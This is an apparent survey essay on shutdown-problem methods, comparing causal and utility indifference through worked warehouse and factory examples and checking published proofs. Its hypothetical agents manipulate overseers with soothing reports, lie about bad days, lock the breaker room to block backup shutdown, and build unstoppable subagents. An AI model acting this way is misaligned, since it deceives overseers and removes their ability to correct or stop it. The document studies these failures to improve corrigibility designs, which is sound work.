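The causally indifferent agent manipulates the overseer and then obeys any shutdown request the overseer still makes. The overseer gains 1 in the half of cases where running is better. In a quarter of cases, stopping is better but the manipulation works, and the overseer loses 3. In the remaining quarter, the overseer requests shutdown and the agent stops. The overseer's expected utility is 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, so the overseer would have done better to keep the agent switched off.

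The utility-indifferent agent chooses the same policy. It ranks its first actions by expected task utility given no request, which is 1 + γ if it manipulates and 1 if it doesn't. Once it sees a request, it maximises its shutdown utility and stops.

These payoffs correct what seem to be slips in the paper. Its figure gives the overseer −4 and −1 for a running agent. Those values would make the expected utility −3/2 instead of the −1/4 that Carey and Everitt report, and would make honest obedience worse than shutdown. Swapping the 3 and the 4 in the printed formula gives −1/4. The figure's rule for requests also conflicts with the description in the text, and the example above follows the text. The agent's choice is the same in either case.

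Increasing the penalty for disobedience, β, doesn't help, because the manipulating agent obeys every request it receives and so never incurs the penalty. The damage happens before the request, when manipulation leaves the overseer no longer vigilant. Carey and Everitt's positive results for both methods assume that an indifferent agent leaves the overseer vigilant, and this example shows how that assumption can fail.

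#### Where the bonus might come from

The example doesn't explain why manipulation earns a bonus, but there are plausible reasons. For instance, the warehouse agent might write a daily report. If the report plays down faults, the sales office sends more orders, which raises the agent's task utility. The overseer reads the same report and sometimes misses a fault that should have led to a shutdown, even though the agent was only trying to get more orders.

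Designers could make the agent ignore all of its influence on the overseer's beliefs. This would work if the bonus came from the overseer, for example because a cheerful overseer gave the agent more parcels to sort, but here the orders come from the sales office. The designers would also have to make the agent ignore its influence on the sales office, even though winning orders honestly may be part of its job.

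The designers could instead penalise misleading reports by more than the orders are worth, but they would then need to be able to recognise a misleading report. Indifference methods are attractive partly because they don't require this ability.

### When another variable stands in for the one the agent ignores

A learning agent can also end up manipulating people through a variable closely linked to the one its designers made it indifferent to. In 2020, Carey and colleagues proposed a way to stop a content recommender from changing its users' opinions. The recommender would choose posts by predicting what users would click on if they still had their original opinions. They warned that removing the incentive to influence one variable does little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it.

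Armstrong and Gorman (2021) develop this into an objection in *Counterfactual control incentives*. Their example is a mobile game that earns money by selling weapons and uses an AI to choose an opponent for each new player. If a skilled opponent wins with an expensive weapon, the new player may credit the weapon and buy one.

To stop the AI from profiting by distorting how players rank the weapons, the designers tell it to predict purchases as if each player's ranking hadn't changed. In the example, a longsword and an expensive mace are equally good, and the player knows this at the start. After a match against the mace, the player overrates it and has also begun to learn how to use it.

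In the AI's data, these two changes always occur together, so two explanations fit the data equally well:

- Players buy the mace because they overrate it. If the ranking hadn't changed, they would buy the cheaper longsword, so the AI gains nothing by showing them the mace.
- Players buy the mace because they have learned how to use it. They would buy it even if the ranking hadn't changed, so the AI keeps showing it to them.

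The AI never sees a player who has learned to use the mace but hasn't started to overrate it, so it can't learn from ordinary experience which explanation is right. With more varied data it might find a few such players, but they could be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores a weapon's power and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on the artist.

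#### How serious is the objection?

A researcher behind the original proposal agreed in the comments that removing a control incentive doesn't make a variable safe from the agent's influence. The group had by then started using the term "*instrumental* control incentive" to distinguish influence that serves a goal from influence that is a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem was worse than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

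Another commenter defended the method as a partial remedy, with the example of a recommender that picks a sequence of five posts. A user has a 50% chance of following each link to a cat post, and otherwise leaves the site. The user has only a 40% chance of following a link to a first panda post, but anyone who reads it becomes so keen on pandas that they follow every later panda link.

Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts, so an ordinary recommender shows the pandas. A recommender that ignores its effect on opinions gives each panda link a 40% chance of being clicked, for a total of about 0.66 clicks, so it shows the cats. The commenter prefers to say that such methods "suppress" an incentive rather than remove it, and notes that if every available post changes people's opinions, the recommender will change them whichever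 posts it shows.

Both sides seem to be right, but under different conditions. The panda example assumes the recommender already knows what users would do if their opinions stayed the same. Armstrong and Gorman ask how it could learn that.

A shutdown agent that learns from past records faces the same difficulty. Suppose that on every day the warehouse agent sent a soothing report, the overseer let it run and it earned 10, and on every other day the overseer stopped it and it earned 0. The agent must predict what it would earn if it sent no report and "no request" were imposed. The correct prediction is 10 if the shutdown requests caused the difference in earnings, and 0 if the reports did. An agent that concludes the reports caused it will keep sending soothing reports, even though its objective ignores its influence on requests.

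Designers can settle this question by experiment. If they block requests at random on some days without a report, the agent will see that it still earns 10. Armstrong and Gorman similarly suggest basing the counterfactual on a random future event that is independent of everything the agent does now. This is easier with a button, which designers can jam, than with a person's opinion, which is hard to hold fixed while everything else changes.

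#### When a second system adapts

An agent can also regain a motive through another system that learns. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning with two components. The actor chooses actions to get a high score from the critic, which learns to predict the reward each action will bring.

In a causal diagram of the actor alone, no path runs from its action through the state of the world to its score, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state. But the critic gives high scores to actions that change the state in ways that increase reward, and the actor learns to take those actions. The actor therefore behaves as if it were trying to control the state.

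A critic that scored the warehouse agent's actions by the output that followed could reward reassuring reports in the same way. Designers would have to apply the indifference method to what the critic predicts as well as to the diagram of the agent it trains.

### Blocking the overseer's backup

Taylor's die illustration of causal indifference has a second problem, besides the bad bets that come from treating a button press as unrelated to its causes. The agent plans for cases in which a hidden mechanism keeps the button up however hard anyone pushes. In some of these cases people do push, nothing happens, and they try to stop the agent another way, with bombs in Taylor's example. Since the bombs would interfere with the agent's task, it prefers plans in which people don't use them, and it might manipulate people psychologically to bring this about.

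Suppose the warehouse overseer tries to press the button on half of all days, and the agent's task utility is 10 for a full day's work. If the button stays up on a day when the overseer tries to press it, there is an 80% chance that the overseer goes to the breaker room and cuts the power before the agent gains any utility. With "no press" imposed, the agent expects 10 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 6. Locking the breaker room lowers its utility by 1 but prevents the power cut, so it then expects 9.

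If pressing the button reliably stops the agent, the agent has no use for the breaker in the case where the button is pressed, so it locks the room to keep the overseer away from the breaker. It has a motive to block every intervention by the overseer except pressing the button.

#### A faulty link complicates the choice

The agent may also value the breaker as a way to carry out a shutdown. Suppose the link from the button to the relay fails half the time, as in the earlier repair example, and continuing to run after the button is pressed has a shutdown utility of −100. If the agent does keep running, the overseer again has an 80% chance of cutting the power. A repair lowers utility by 1 unit.

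| First action | Task utility with "no press" imposed | Shutdown utility with "press" imposed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | −10 | −4 |
| Lock the breaker room | 9 | −50 | −41 |
| Repair the link | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Repair the link and lock the room | 8 | 0 | **8** |

While the link is faulty, the agent would rather leave the breaker room open than lock it. But its best plan is to repair the link and then lock the room. An overseer who saw only the repair might take it as a sign that the agent cared about being stoppable.

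Locking the room gains the agent 3 units of task utility, but the expected loss is 80 units times the probability that the link fails. The agent therefore locks the room if that probability is below 3.75%. A penalty of a million instead of 100 would lower the threshold to 0.000375%, so the agent would keep the breaker available unless the link was almost perfectly reliable.

But a large penalty doesn't protect the overseer from manipulation. The agent could persuade the overseer that a button that won't go down is harmless, without changing the overseer's belief that they should cut the power if the button goes down and the agent keeps running. This prevents the interference the agent wants to avoid and keeps the help it wants. If the link is faulty and persuasion takes 1 unit, the agent scores 9 − 10 = −1, compared with −4 for doing nothing. A larger penalty doesn't change this comparison,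 because the breaker still works just as well whenever the button is down.

If the button later actually jammed, the overseer would push it, see it stay up and leave the breaker alone. Taylor considers having the designers tell people not to use other means when the button fails, but finds this brittle and unrealistic. That instruction would also take away the backup when it is needed.

#### Does an earlier intervention help?

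The problem depends on where in the causal chain the designers intervene. The die sets the position of the button, so the overseer still wants to stop the agent in the case the agent imagines. If the designers instead set the overseer's decision to "no request", the overseer doesn't want to stop the agent and never goes to the breaker. Locking the room then scores 9, while leaving it open scores 10.

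However, this protects only the decision the designers chose. A fire officer might also cut the power, say on a fifth of days. The agent would expect 10 × 0.8 = 8 with the room open and 9 with it locked, so it would lock the room. To a causally indifferent agent, any shutdown that doesn't count as a request is an ordinary obstacle to its task. Designers would have to list everyone who may stop the agent and every way they may do it, including ways nobody has thought of yet.

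Taylor writes that both problems affect utility indifference too. This is clearest for Armstrong's version, in which the agent bases its compensation on the rare cases where someone sends a shutdown signal and a random event blocks it. People in those cases have just seen their signal fail, so they are especially likely to try something else.

The version by Soares and colleagues has the agent choose its actions on the assumption that the button is not pressed. If the button works, this means nobody wanted to press it, so nobody goes to the breaker either. The agent therefore gains nothing by locking the breaker room, and would lose 1 unit by doing so. But it has no more reason to keep the breaker working than to maintain the button.

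### Harm as a side effect

An agent can damage oversight even if it gains nothing from the damage, directly or indirectly. How likely this is depends on how well the thing it affects withstands unmotivated action, which Farquhar and colleagues call being *stable*. Something stable can still be *manipulable*, meaning that deliberate action can easily cause harm.

They compare this to the difference between safety and security in computing. If a program makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their files, few will erase them by accident, but the prompt won't stop anyone who wants to erase them. A secret password would guard against both accidental and deliberate deletion. Removing an agent's motive helps most with systems like the typed prompt, which withstand accidents but not attacks. A system that breaks by accident is unsafe around the agent, whatever the agent's motives.

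#### The barging test

In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives, a broader family that includes causal indifference, in two simulated environments. In one, the ice-cream game, an agent can push a person into a river to open a shorter path. The researchers scored each agent by its training reward and by a corrected reward that subtracts 11 for pushing the person. Designers of a real system wouldn't have the corrected reward, but it shows what the training reward leaves out.

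| Agent | Behaviour | Training reward | Reward after counting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Pushes the person, takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random actions 10% of the time | Takes the long path unless it has pushed the person by accident | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent earns one unit of reward, while the standard agent earns ten. The designers want this, because the other nine units depend on pushing someone. The clumsy agent earns more than the careful one because each accident opens the short path, but it does slightly worse once we count the harm.

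As Farquhar and colleagues note, the game is simple enough that a penalty for pushing would have worked just as well. It shows that the objective removes the motive to push, but it provides little evidence about stability, because the only side effects come from random actions that the experimenters added.

#### The recommendation test

The other test does examine an unstable environment, a simulation of content recommendation that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a sample of users, and a small neural network chooses an article for each. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. All users also become slightly more interested in the topics they see.

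Each network learns to predict clicks, and a second training process replaces the least successful networks with the most successful every 10 steps. Without intervention, the system gradually attracts predictable users and makes their tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to build loyalty through good service. They changed the score that decides which networks survive, so that a network gained nothing by changing its users' preferences. To estimate what those preferences would otherwise have been, they used the three methods described earlier: a fixed state, a state baseline in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step, and a policy baseline that recommends articles at random.

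Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment with 100 random seeds, for 2,000 steps each. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the simulated random policy did marginally better. None of them noticeably reduced the accuracy of the recommendations or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to the training time.

None of them stopped the drift. Even random article recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always grow more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing users topics they already like. The remaining drift comes from doing the job well, so removing the recommender's incentive to cause drift can't eliminate it.

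An earlier method that moves networks between groups of users shows the same thing. It seemed to work at first, because the moves slowed the networks' learning and poor recommendations changed people less. Later it made the recommendations more accurate, and users' preferences drifted further.

Both experiments are small demonstrations, and neither involves an overseer or a shutdown button. The recommenders were networks with a single layer of 100 units, far simpler than current AI agents. Hudson's later experiment used language models and a monitor, but it tested a different objective and measured whether the models chose to disable the monitor, not whether they damaged it by accident.

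#### Is the overseer stable?

The recommendation result suggests how a good agent could weaken its own oversight. An overseer who sees nothing go wrong may gradually stop checking. Suppose the warehouse overseer starts with a 95% chance of checking the display each day, and each trouble-free day lowers that chance by 1% of its current value. After 100 such days, the chance is about 35%. The better the agent works, the sooner this happens, and an indifferent agent has no more reason to prevent it than to repair a frozen display.

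Farquhar and colleagues reply that stability may still be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates an agent's reward, and for systems that already withstand competitive pressure. They suggest that political preferences may belong to the second group, because people hear from many competing sides and most can still think for themselves.

The argument is strongest for the mechanical parts of oversight. Designers can put the wire and relay in a locked cabinet with their own power supply, so the agent's ordinary work is unlikely to disturb them. The overseer is harder to isolate, because the job is to watch the agent. Experience with competing pressures also protects people only against similar pressures. An overseer who can resist a persuasive salesperson may still grow careless after months of flawless work by the agent.

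Farquhar and colleagues admit that stability seems hard to prove. One example of ordinary behaviour with a bad result is enough to show that a system is unstable. But if a system is manipulable, some behaviour harms it, and an agent might find that behaviour while pursuing something else. In their example, the content a user finds most interesting would also radicalise them. A recommender that looks only for interesting content will then radicalise the user as reliably as one that tries to.

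They conclude that stability is an empirical matter and a matter of degree. They add that several earlier methods for removing an agent's motives rely on it as an unstated assumption. For a shutdown button, designers could measure how often overseers notice deliberately planted faults after weeks or months of working with the agent. A good result would apply only to the agent and kind of work tested, so designers would need to repeat the measurement whenever either changed.

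## Which shutdown requirements does each method meet?

Causal indifference meets more of the shutdown requirements than utility indifference, but it yields less task utility. Neither method ensures that the overseer asks for shutdown at the right times, so the proofs that these methods make an agent safe to oversee have to assume that the overseer does.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt use a standard with three conditions. In these formulas, U is the overseer's utility, and U_{S=0} is what that utility would be if the agent and all its subagents stopped. An agent is *shutdown instructable* if:

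1. It is obedient: P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1. If we impose a shutdown request, whatever the circumstances, the agent and its subagents stop.
2. It ensures vigilance: with probability 1, the overseer requests shutdown whenever E[U] is lower than E[U_{S=0}], given what the overseer has observed.
3. It is cautious: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. On average, stopping the agent leaves the overseer no worse off than a neutral level, which we call zero.

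A vigilant overseer may request shutdown more often than necessary, but not less often.

Suppose the warehouse agent's work is worth 10 to the overseer on 90% of days and −200 on the other 10%, and the overseer can tell which days are bad. Stopping the agent is worth 0, except in the last row of the table.

| Which condition fails | Good days | Bad days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 (the overseer asks, and the agent stops) | 9 |
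| Obedience | 10 | −200 (the overseer asks, but the agent runs on) | −11 |
| Vigilance | 10 | −200 (the overseer doesn't ask) | −11 |
| Caution | 10 | −200 (stopping would be worth −300, so the overseer doesn't ask) | −11 |

In the last row, the agent has wired the refrigeration through itself, so shutting the agent down would spoil the stock. The agent would obey a shutdown request, but the overseer is right not to make one. Carey and Everitt include caution as a requirement to rule out agents that avoid shutdown by making themselves indispensable.

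Nayebi restates caution as a requirement that immediate shutdown have a non-negative expected value in the starting situation. The refrigeration agent could meet this requirement because it does its wiring later. It fails Carey and Everitt's version because they calculate the value of stopping under the agent's actual policy.

#### Why the overseer comes out ahead

The three conditions together guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. To see why, divide the overseer's possible observations into two groups:

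- If stopping the agent has a higher expected utility than letting it run, a vigilant overseer asks and an obedient agent stops. The overseer therefore gets exactly the utility of stopping.
- In all other cases, what actually happens is at least as good for the overseer as stopping the agent.

Averaging over both groups gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}], and caution makes the right-hand side at least zero.

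This guarantee is weak because, if stopping is harmless, an agent can meet all three conditions by switching itself off before doing any work. The guarantee therefore does not cover the fifth desideratum, that the agent should otherwise maximise its task utility.

An agent can also benefit people without meeting the standard. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates a person's request and then does the opposite of what the person asks. The chatbot still stops when it should if it has worked out what the person really wants. More generally, Nayebi proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to the human guarantees the other.

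#### The weak form

A *weakly* shutdown instructable agent ensures vigilance and is cautious, but it only has to obey requests that actually occur, which means P(S≠0, H=0) = 0.

Suppose the agent uses a forklift at night that nobody can stop, but the overseer never requests shutdown then because the night work always goes well. The agent never fails to carry out a request, so it can be weakly instructable. But if we imposed a request at night, the forklift would keep running, so the agent isn't fully obedient.

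The weak form still guarantees that E[U] ≥ 0, because the argument above uses only requests that the overseer actually makes. It offers less protection if the overseer's wishes change. If the warehouse starts to store chemicals, the overseer may want to stop the night work, but the forklift will keep running.

Carey and Everitt connect this to *non-obstruction*, an idea from the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner. An agent is non-obstructive if the overseer would do at least as well with it as by shutting it down, across a range of changes in what the overseer wants and asks for. They prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that preserves vigilance. The chatbot that reverses requests fails this test because, if the person came to want only to be obeyed, it would give them an expected utility of −1, compared with 0 for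 shutting it down.

Other definitions of accepting shutdown are weaker. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting shutdown if it eventually shuts down. The paper acknowledges that such an agent could resist for a while or improperly influence the decision to shut it down. The paper describes shutdown instructability as the stronger and more nuanced definition.

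### How the standard compares with the four marks

Carey and Everitt match obedience to three of the four informal criteria for corrigibility. An obedient agent assists with shutdown (the first criterion), ensures that a shutdown request leads to a full stop (the third), and ensures that its subagents can be stopped (the fourth). For the third criterion, obedience covers a broken link between the button and the agent, but not a frozen display, which affects whether the overseer makes a request at all.

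The second mark, for the requirement that forbids attempts to manipulate or deceive, is less well supported. Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance can't use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown, but their definition seems to allow some of these tactics.

Suppose a bad day is worth −50 instead of −200, and the agent reports every day that all is well. The report carries no information, so the overseer can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 from letting the agent run. That is better than stopping it, so an overseer who never asks for shutdown counts as vigilant. If the agent is also obedient and cautious, it is shutdown instructable, even though it avoids shutdown on every bad day by lying. With honest reports, the overseer could have stopped the agent on bad days and expected 9.

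The standard limits how much harm the lie can do, because if bad days were worth −200, a vigilant overseer would have to stop the agent every day.

Carey and Everitt accept that other forms of manipulation remain possible if the agent does enough good to offset them. For example, an agent might cure cancer and also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. It might even manipulate the overseer into being vigilant. A vigilant overseer may request shutdown too often, so an agent that provokes needless requests can still meet the standard. The third desideratum, however, is that the agent should have no incentive to provoke them.

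### Propositions 16 and 17

Carey and Everitt prove one result about each method. In both, the shutdown utility is −k if the agent or any subagent is still running, and 0 otherwise.

| | Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Causal indifference (Proposition 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance | Every first action that is best for the task, given no request, leaves the overseer vigilant | For every large enough k, the optimal policy leaves the overseer vigilant |
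| Ability to stop | Every such first action leaves the agent able to obey the requests that occur | At least one obedient policy exists |
| Chance of a request | Under every policy, "request" and "no request" both have positive probability | No condition |
| Caution | Every policy is cautious | For every large enough k, the optimal policy is cautious |
| Result for some k | Weakly shutdown instructable | Shutdown instructable |

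The condition on the ability to stop makes the biggest practical difference. In the heavy machinery example, building unstoppable machines has a task utility of 100, and building stoppable ones has 99. The utility-indifferent agent does best by building the unstoppable machines, and then it can't obey a shutdown instruction, so Proposition 16 doesn't apply. Proposition 17 requires only that the agent could have built the stoppable machines.

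Utility indifference requires both outcomes (a request and no request) to be possible, because its compensating term averages over the cases with each outcome. If either outcome never happens, the average is undefined. Causal indifference imposes each outcome by intervention, so neither has to occur naturally.

The same difference explains why only causal indifference achieves the full form. A utility-indifferent agent gains nothing by preparing for a night-time request that never happens, because that request has no effect on its expected utility. With causal indifference, the request arrives at night too under do(H=0), and the unstoppable forklift incurs the penalty.

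Both propositions assume vigilance and caution, and prove only that the agent will obey. Carey and Everitt call the link between indifference and vigilance a "bridging assumption". They show how it can fail with an example that meets all the other conditions of both propositions, in which an agent manipulates its overseer for a small bonus. In a 2024 thesis, Carey says that we still need a theory of how to ensure vigilance, and in particular of how to motivate an AI system to give its overseer the necessary information.

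#### How a large penalty forces obedience

The proof for causal indifference compares the worst obedient policy with the best disobedient one. Let M be the largest absolute value of expected task utility that any policy can have when we impose "no request". Let p be the smallest probability that a disobedient policy keeps running after an imposed request. The model has finitely many policies, so p is greater than zero.

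- A disobedient policy scores at most M − k × p.
- An obedient policy never incurs the penalty, so it scores at least −M.

If k is greater than 2M/p, every obedient policy beats every disobedient one. If M is 10 and p is 5%, any k above 400 is enough. If p is instead one in a million, this bound rises to 20 million.

The printed proof instead defines M as the absolute value of the highest expected task utility. That doesn't work if the highest is 0 and an obedient policy could have an expected task utility of −100. Using the largest absolute value fixes the proof, so the proposition still holds.

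The proof for utility indifference is similar, but the agent has already chosen its first action, and the penalty applies only when a request comes. If requests come on 1% of days and the agent keeps running after 5% of them, p is 0.05%, and k must exceed 40,000.

Proposition 17 also requires a policy that is certain to obey. If every available link has some chance of failing, no such policy exists, so the proposition guarantees nothing about the result. A causally indifferent agent may still choose the most reliable link, as it does in the earlier repair example.

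#### An apparent misprint in the algorithm

Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm for utility indifference differs from the 2015 definition in one important place. After a request, Soares and colleagues give the agent its shutdown utility plus a compensating term, U_S + f, but the last line of the printed algorithm gives it the task utility plus the same term, U_N + f.

An agent that followed the printed line would ignore shutdown requests. After a press, f is fixed, so the agent would choose the action with the highest task utility and keep working.

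The agent would also gain by making shutdown worse, because the compensating term subtracts the expected shutdown utility and the formula as printed never adds it back. Suppose the agent in the heavy machinery example earns as much task utility after a press as it would without one. After a press, it would get 99 + 99 = 198 with stoppable machines and 100 + 1,100 = 1,200 with unstoppable ones.

Carey and Everitt can't have intended this. An earlier line of the same algorithm uses U_S to choose the second action, and their proof relies on the 2015 result about agents with the original definition. Carey's thesis reprints the line unchanged. An implementation needs U_S instead of U_N in the branch for a request. Proposition 16 is about the corrected version.

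### The requirements one by one

The table below shows how well each method meets the five desiderata from 2015 and two informal criteria that those desiderata omit or only partly cover. "Utility indifference" means the version by Soares and colleagues, which conditions on whether the button is pressed. The verdicts are based on the published theorems and the examples worked through earlier.

| Requirement | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
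|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down on request | Yes, if its first action has left it able to stop | Yes, if an obedient policy exists and the penalty is large enough |
| 2. No incentive to prevent a request | Only if requests are unrelated to how well the task is going | Yes, but only for what the designers count as a request |
| 3. No incentive to cause a request | Only if the agent can't arrange for requests to follow bad news | Yes |
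| 4. Build only subagents that obey | No, unless stoppable ones are at least as good for the task | Yes, if the task utility lost is below a limit set by the weights and the penalty |
| 5. Otherwise maximise task utility | Yes, but as if no request will come | Only after it sees that no request has come; before that, it also prepares for shutdown |
| Repair safety measures or notify people | No, unless doing so also helps the task or manages the news | Yes for faults that stop a request from working, if repair is worth the cost; no for faults that prevent a request |
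| Do not manipulate or deceive | No; it may do either if this helps the task | No; it may do either to help the task or to get a fault repaired |

A "yes" in the second or third row means only that the agent has no motive to influence the request. It may still influence the request as a side effect of its work.

Armstrong's version of utility indifference does better on those two rows, because the agent can't gain by tying requests to bad news unless it can influence the random event that blocks the signal. Soares and colleagues write that this version also avoids the failure on the fourth desideratum, but under the formula Armstrong published in 2015, the agent would still build the unstoppable machines. The agent also still accepts bad bets.

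### Stoppable subagents against task utility

The fourth and fifth requirements conflict whenever keeping subagents stoppable lowers task utility, even slightly, as it does with the heavy machinery. Soares and colleagues ask what it should mean for an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour but maximise U_N "otherwise".

If "otherwise" means "until a request comes", the result is utility indifference and unstoppable machines. If it means "among the plans that keep everything stoppable", the agent must accept any loss of task utility to stay stoppable. Causal indifference can instead limit how much task utility the agent will give up to stay stoppable, but the large penalty in Proposition 17 raises that limit until the agent accepts any loss.

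Suppose stoppable machines have a task utility of 1 and unstoppable ones have 100. With equal weights and a penalty of 50, the unstoppable machines score 100 − 50 = 50, so the agent builds them. With a penalty of 201, large enough for the proof, they score −101, so the agent builds the stoppable machines and gives up 99% of the task utility it could have had.

Designers therefore can't both guarantee obedience and set a low limit on what the AI may sacrifice for it. The guarantee amounts to preserving shutdown "at all costs", which Soares and colleagues rejected because it could lead to endless rechecking.

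#### The cost of waiting

A causally indifferent agent also gives up task utility because it puts off important decisions until it knows whether a request has come, a delay that Taylor describes in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*.

Suppose the overseer decides at noon whether to stop the warehouse agent. The agent can start loading trucks in the morning, but a shutdown at noon would leave them half loaded and blocking the exits. If it waits until noon to start loading, it ships fewer parcels.

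| Plan | Task utility if no request | Shutdown utility if request | Score under utility indifference | Score under causal indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load in the morning | 10 | −6 | **10** | 4 |
| Wait until noon | 8 | 0 | 8 | **8** |

The causally indifferent agent waits even if the overseer almost never asks it to stop. If requests come on 1% of days, loading in the morning is actually worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 6 = 9.84 on average, and waiting is worth 7.92. If requests come on half of all days, waiting is better, with an average value of 4 compared with 2 for loading in the morning.

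Designers can reduce this loss by changing the weight q on the case without a request. Here the agent loads in the morning if q is above 0.75. But a higher q also makes the agent less willing to keep its subagents stoppable, unless the designers raise the penalty. A higher penalty makes the agent more reluctant to start anything that a shutdown would interrupt.

The agent can gather resources while it waits to make up for some of the lost time. The warehouse agent might hire extra forklifts, which could load trucks quickly in the afternoon or clear the exits after a request. But an overseer might not want an agent to stockpile equipment just before the decision whether to stop it, and none of the five desiderata rules this out.

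#### Is the price worth paying?

Thorstad argues that some solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", a loss of performance in return for safety. Thorstad's example is a different method, in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues train agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In one small game, an agent has two moves to collect coins, or five if it first presses a button that delays shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. The specially trained agent chooses at random between a short game and a long one, so it often misses a coin. If a longer game offered more coins, the loss could grow without limit.

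Thorstad thinks that whether such a loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown, and finds the existing evidence of catastrophic resistance weak. That is a reason to prefer methods that let designers adjust the loss. With causal indifference, designers can choose the weights and the penalty to limit how much task utility the agent gives up to stay stoppable, as long as they don't insist on the guarantee in Proposition 17. They can't limit the agent's losses from bad bets in the same way, because those losses come from treating the request as unrelated to its causes.

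## Do the methods extend from one button press to repeated correction?

Researchers have extended both methods to a button that the overseer may press at any time. They have had less success with an overseer who keeps adjusting the agent's goal. With the many-step version of utility indifference, the agent can still prefer machines that ignore the button. With the many-step versions of causal indifference, the number of imagined cases needed grows rapidly with the number of possible instructions.

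### From one request to many

An overseer often wants to correct an agent without stopping it for good. Hudson gives three reasons for changing an agent's goal: the designers specified it wrongly, the agent learned it wrongly, or people have changed their minds about what they want. Shutdown is then an update that gives the agent the goal of stopping. An update can also be treated as shutting down one agent and replacing it with another.

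Carey and Everitt study a single shutdown request, which they argue is a snapshot of a longer problem in which the agent could shut down at any moment. To analyze Wednesday, for example, we let D₂ be the agent's decision that day and D₁ be all its decisions from Monday and Tuesday. Thursday is a separate shutdown problem, in which D₁ also includes Wednesday's decision. They add that a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

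The argument covers less when a correction changes the agent's goal, because the agent keeps acting afterwards. Suppose the overseer tells the warehouse agent on Tuesday to sort parcels by weight instead of size. Once the agent obeys, its new goal gives it a reason to resist Thursday's instruction to sort by destination, unless that goal also includes some protection against resistance. A single plan also has to pass the test on every day at once.

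To define corrigibility under repeated correction, Hudson considers cases where the overseer's updates silently fail in some future situations, so the agent keeps its goal. The goal is corrigible if the agent's best actions stay the same whichever situations those are. An agent that parks a pallet in front of the button fails this test, because it would leave the pallet alone if presses had no effect. An agent that passes acts the same whether or not updates take effect, so it has no reason to repair a broken update channel unless repair is part of its task.

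### A compensating term that works at any moment

Holtman tests a many-step version of utility indifference in a simulated car factory. At each of 25 steps, the agent can build ten petrol cars or ten electric ones. A petrol car earns 2 units until people press a button and −2 afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Pressing the button therefore changes the agent's goal but leaves it running. If nobody interferes, people press the button after step 6. The agent can also build nine petrol cars and use the rest of its capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

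Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a later press whenever lobbying has any effect. Holtman adds a payment at the moment of the press:

f = (what the agent would earn from here on with its old goal) − (what it would earn from here on with its new goal)

If ten steps remain, petrol cars would earn 200 units under the old goal and electric cars 100 under the new one, ignoring any discount on later rewards. The agent therefore receives a compensating reward of 100 units. It calculates this amount when the button is pressed, so the designers don't need to know the time in advance. In the simulations, the agent builds petrol cars for six steps and then switches to electric ones, however effective lobbying would be.

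Holtman's agent, like Soares and colleagues', plans as though no one will press the button. In one run, just before the press, it gives up a whole step of production to improve a petrol line that it never uses. In another, it lets its electric-car equipment break at step 10, although giving up one car at step 3 would have prevented this.

To correct this neglect, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 units for every step that begins in a state where an agent with the new goal couldn't earn a minimum amount. The agent then gives up the car and saves the equipment. The size of the penalty doesn't depend on when the button is pressed, so it gives the agent no motive to lobby.

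### Does the agent build machines that it can't stop?

In another simulation, the agent can build a second petrol line run by a subagent. It can choose a subagent that stops when the main agent sends it a signal, or an equally expensive one that never stops. Holtman's agent is indifferent between them with the compensating term alone, but builds the stoppable one when the penalty is added.

Holtman also tries giving the agent only 90% of the compensation, which resembles the small change Armstrong and O'Rourke suggested. The agent builds the stoppable line, but it also starts lobbying for the button to be pressed later.

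The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued in an online discussion that the method still produces successors that resist shutdown, because the compensating term cancels any reason the agent has to keep them stoppable. Defenders pointed to the simulation and to Holtman's proof that the agent has an "emergent incentive" to preserve the goal it will follow after a press. Wentworth suspected a mistake in the proof and proposed a test in which the agent chooses between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when someone presses the button. Wentworth predicted the agent would choose the petrol-only machine.

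#### A two-day test

We can check this prediction with Holtman's formula. Suppose each machine makes one car a day for two days, and people may press the button between the two days. Each machine always makes a petrol car worth 2 units on the first day, and makes another on the second day if nobody presses the button. The table shows what happens on the second day if someone does press it. It includes a third machine, which switches to electric cars only when the agent sends a signal, much like the stoppable subagent in the simulation.

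| Machine | Earned under the new goal | What the old goal would have earned | Compensating term | Total for day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the button | −2 | 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 | **2** |
| Reads the button | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 |
| Waits for the agent's signal | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 = 1 | **2** |

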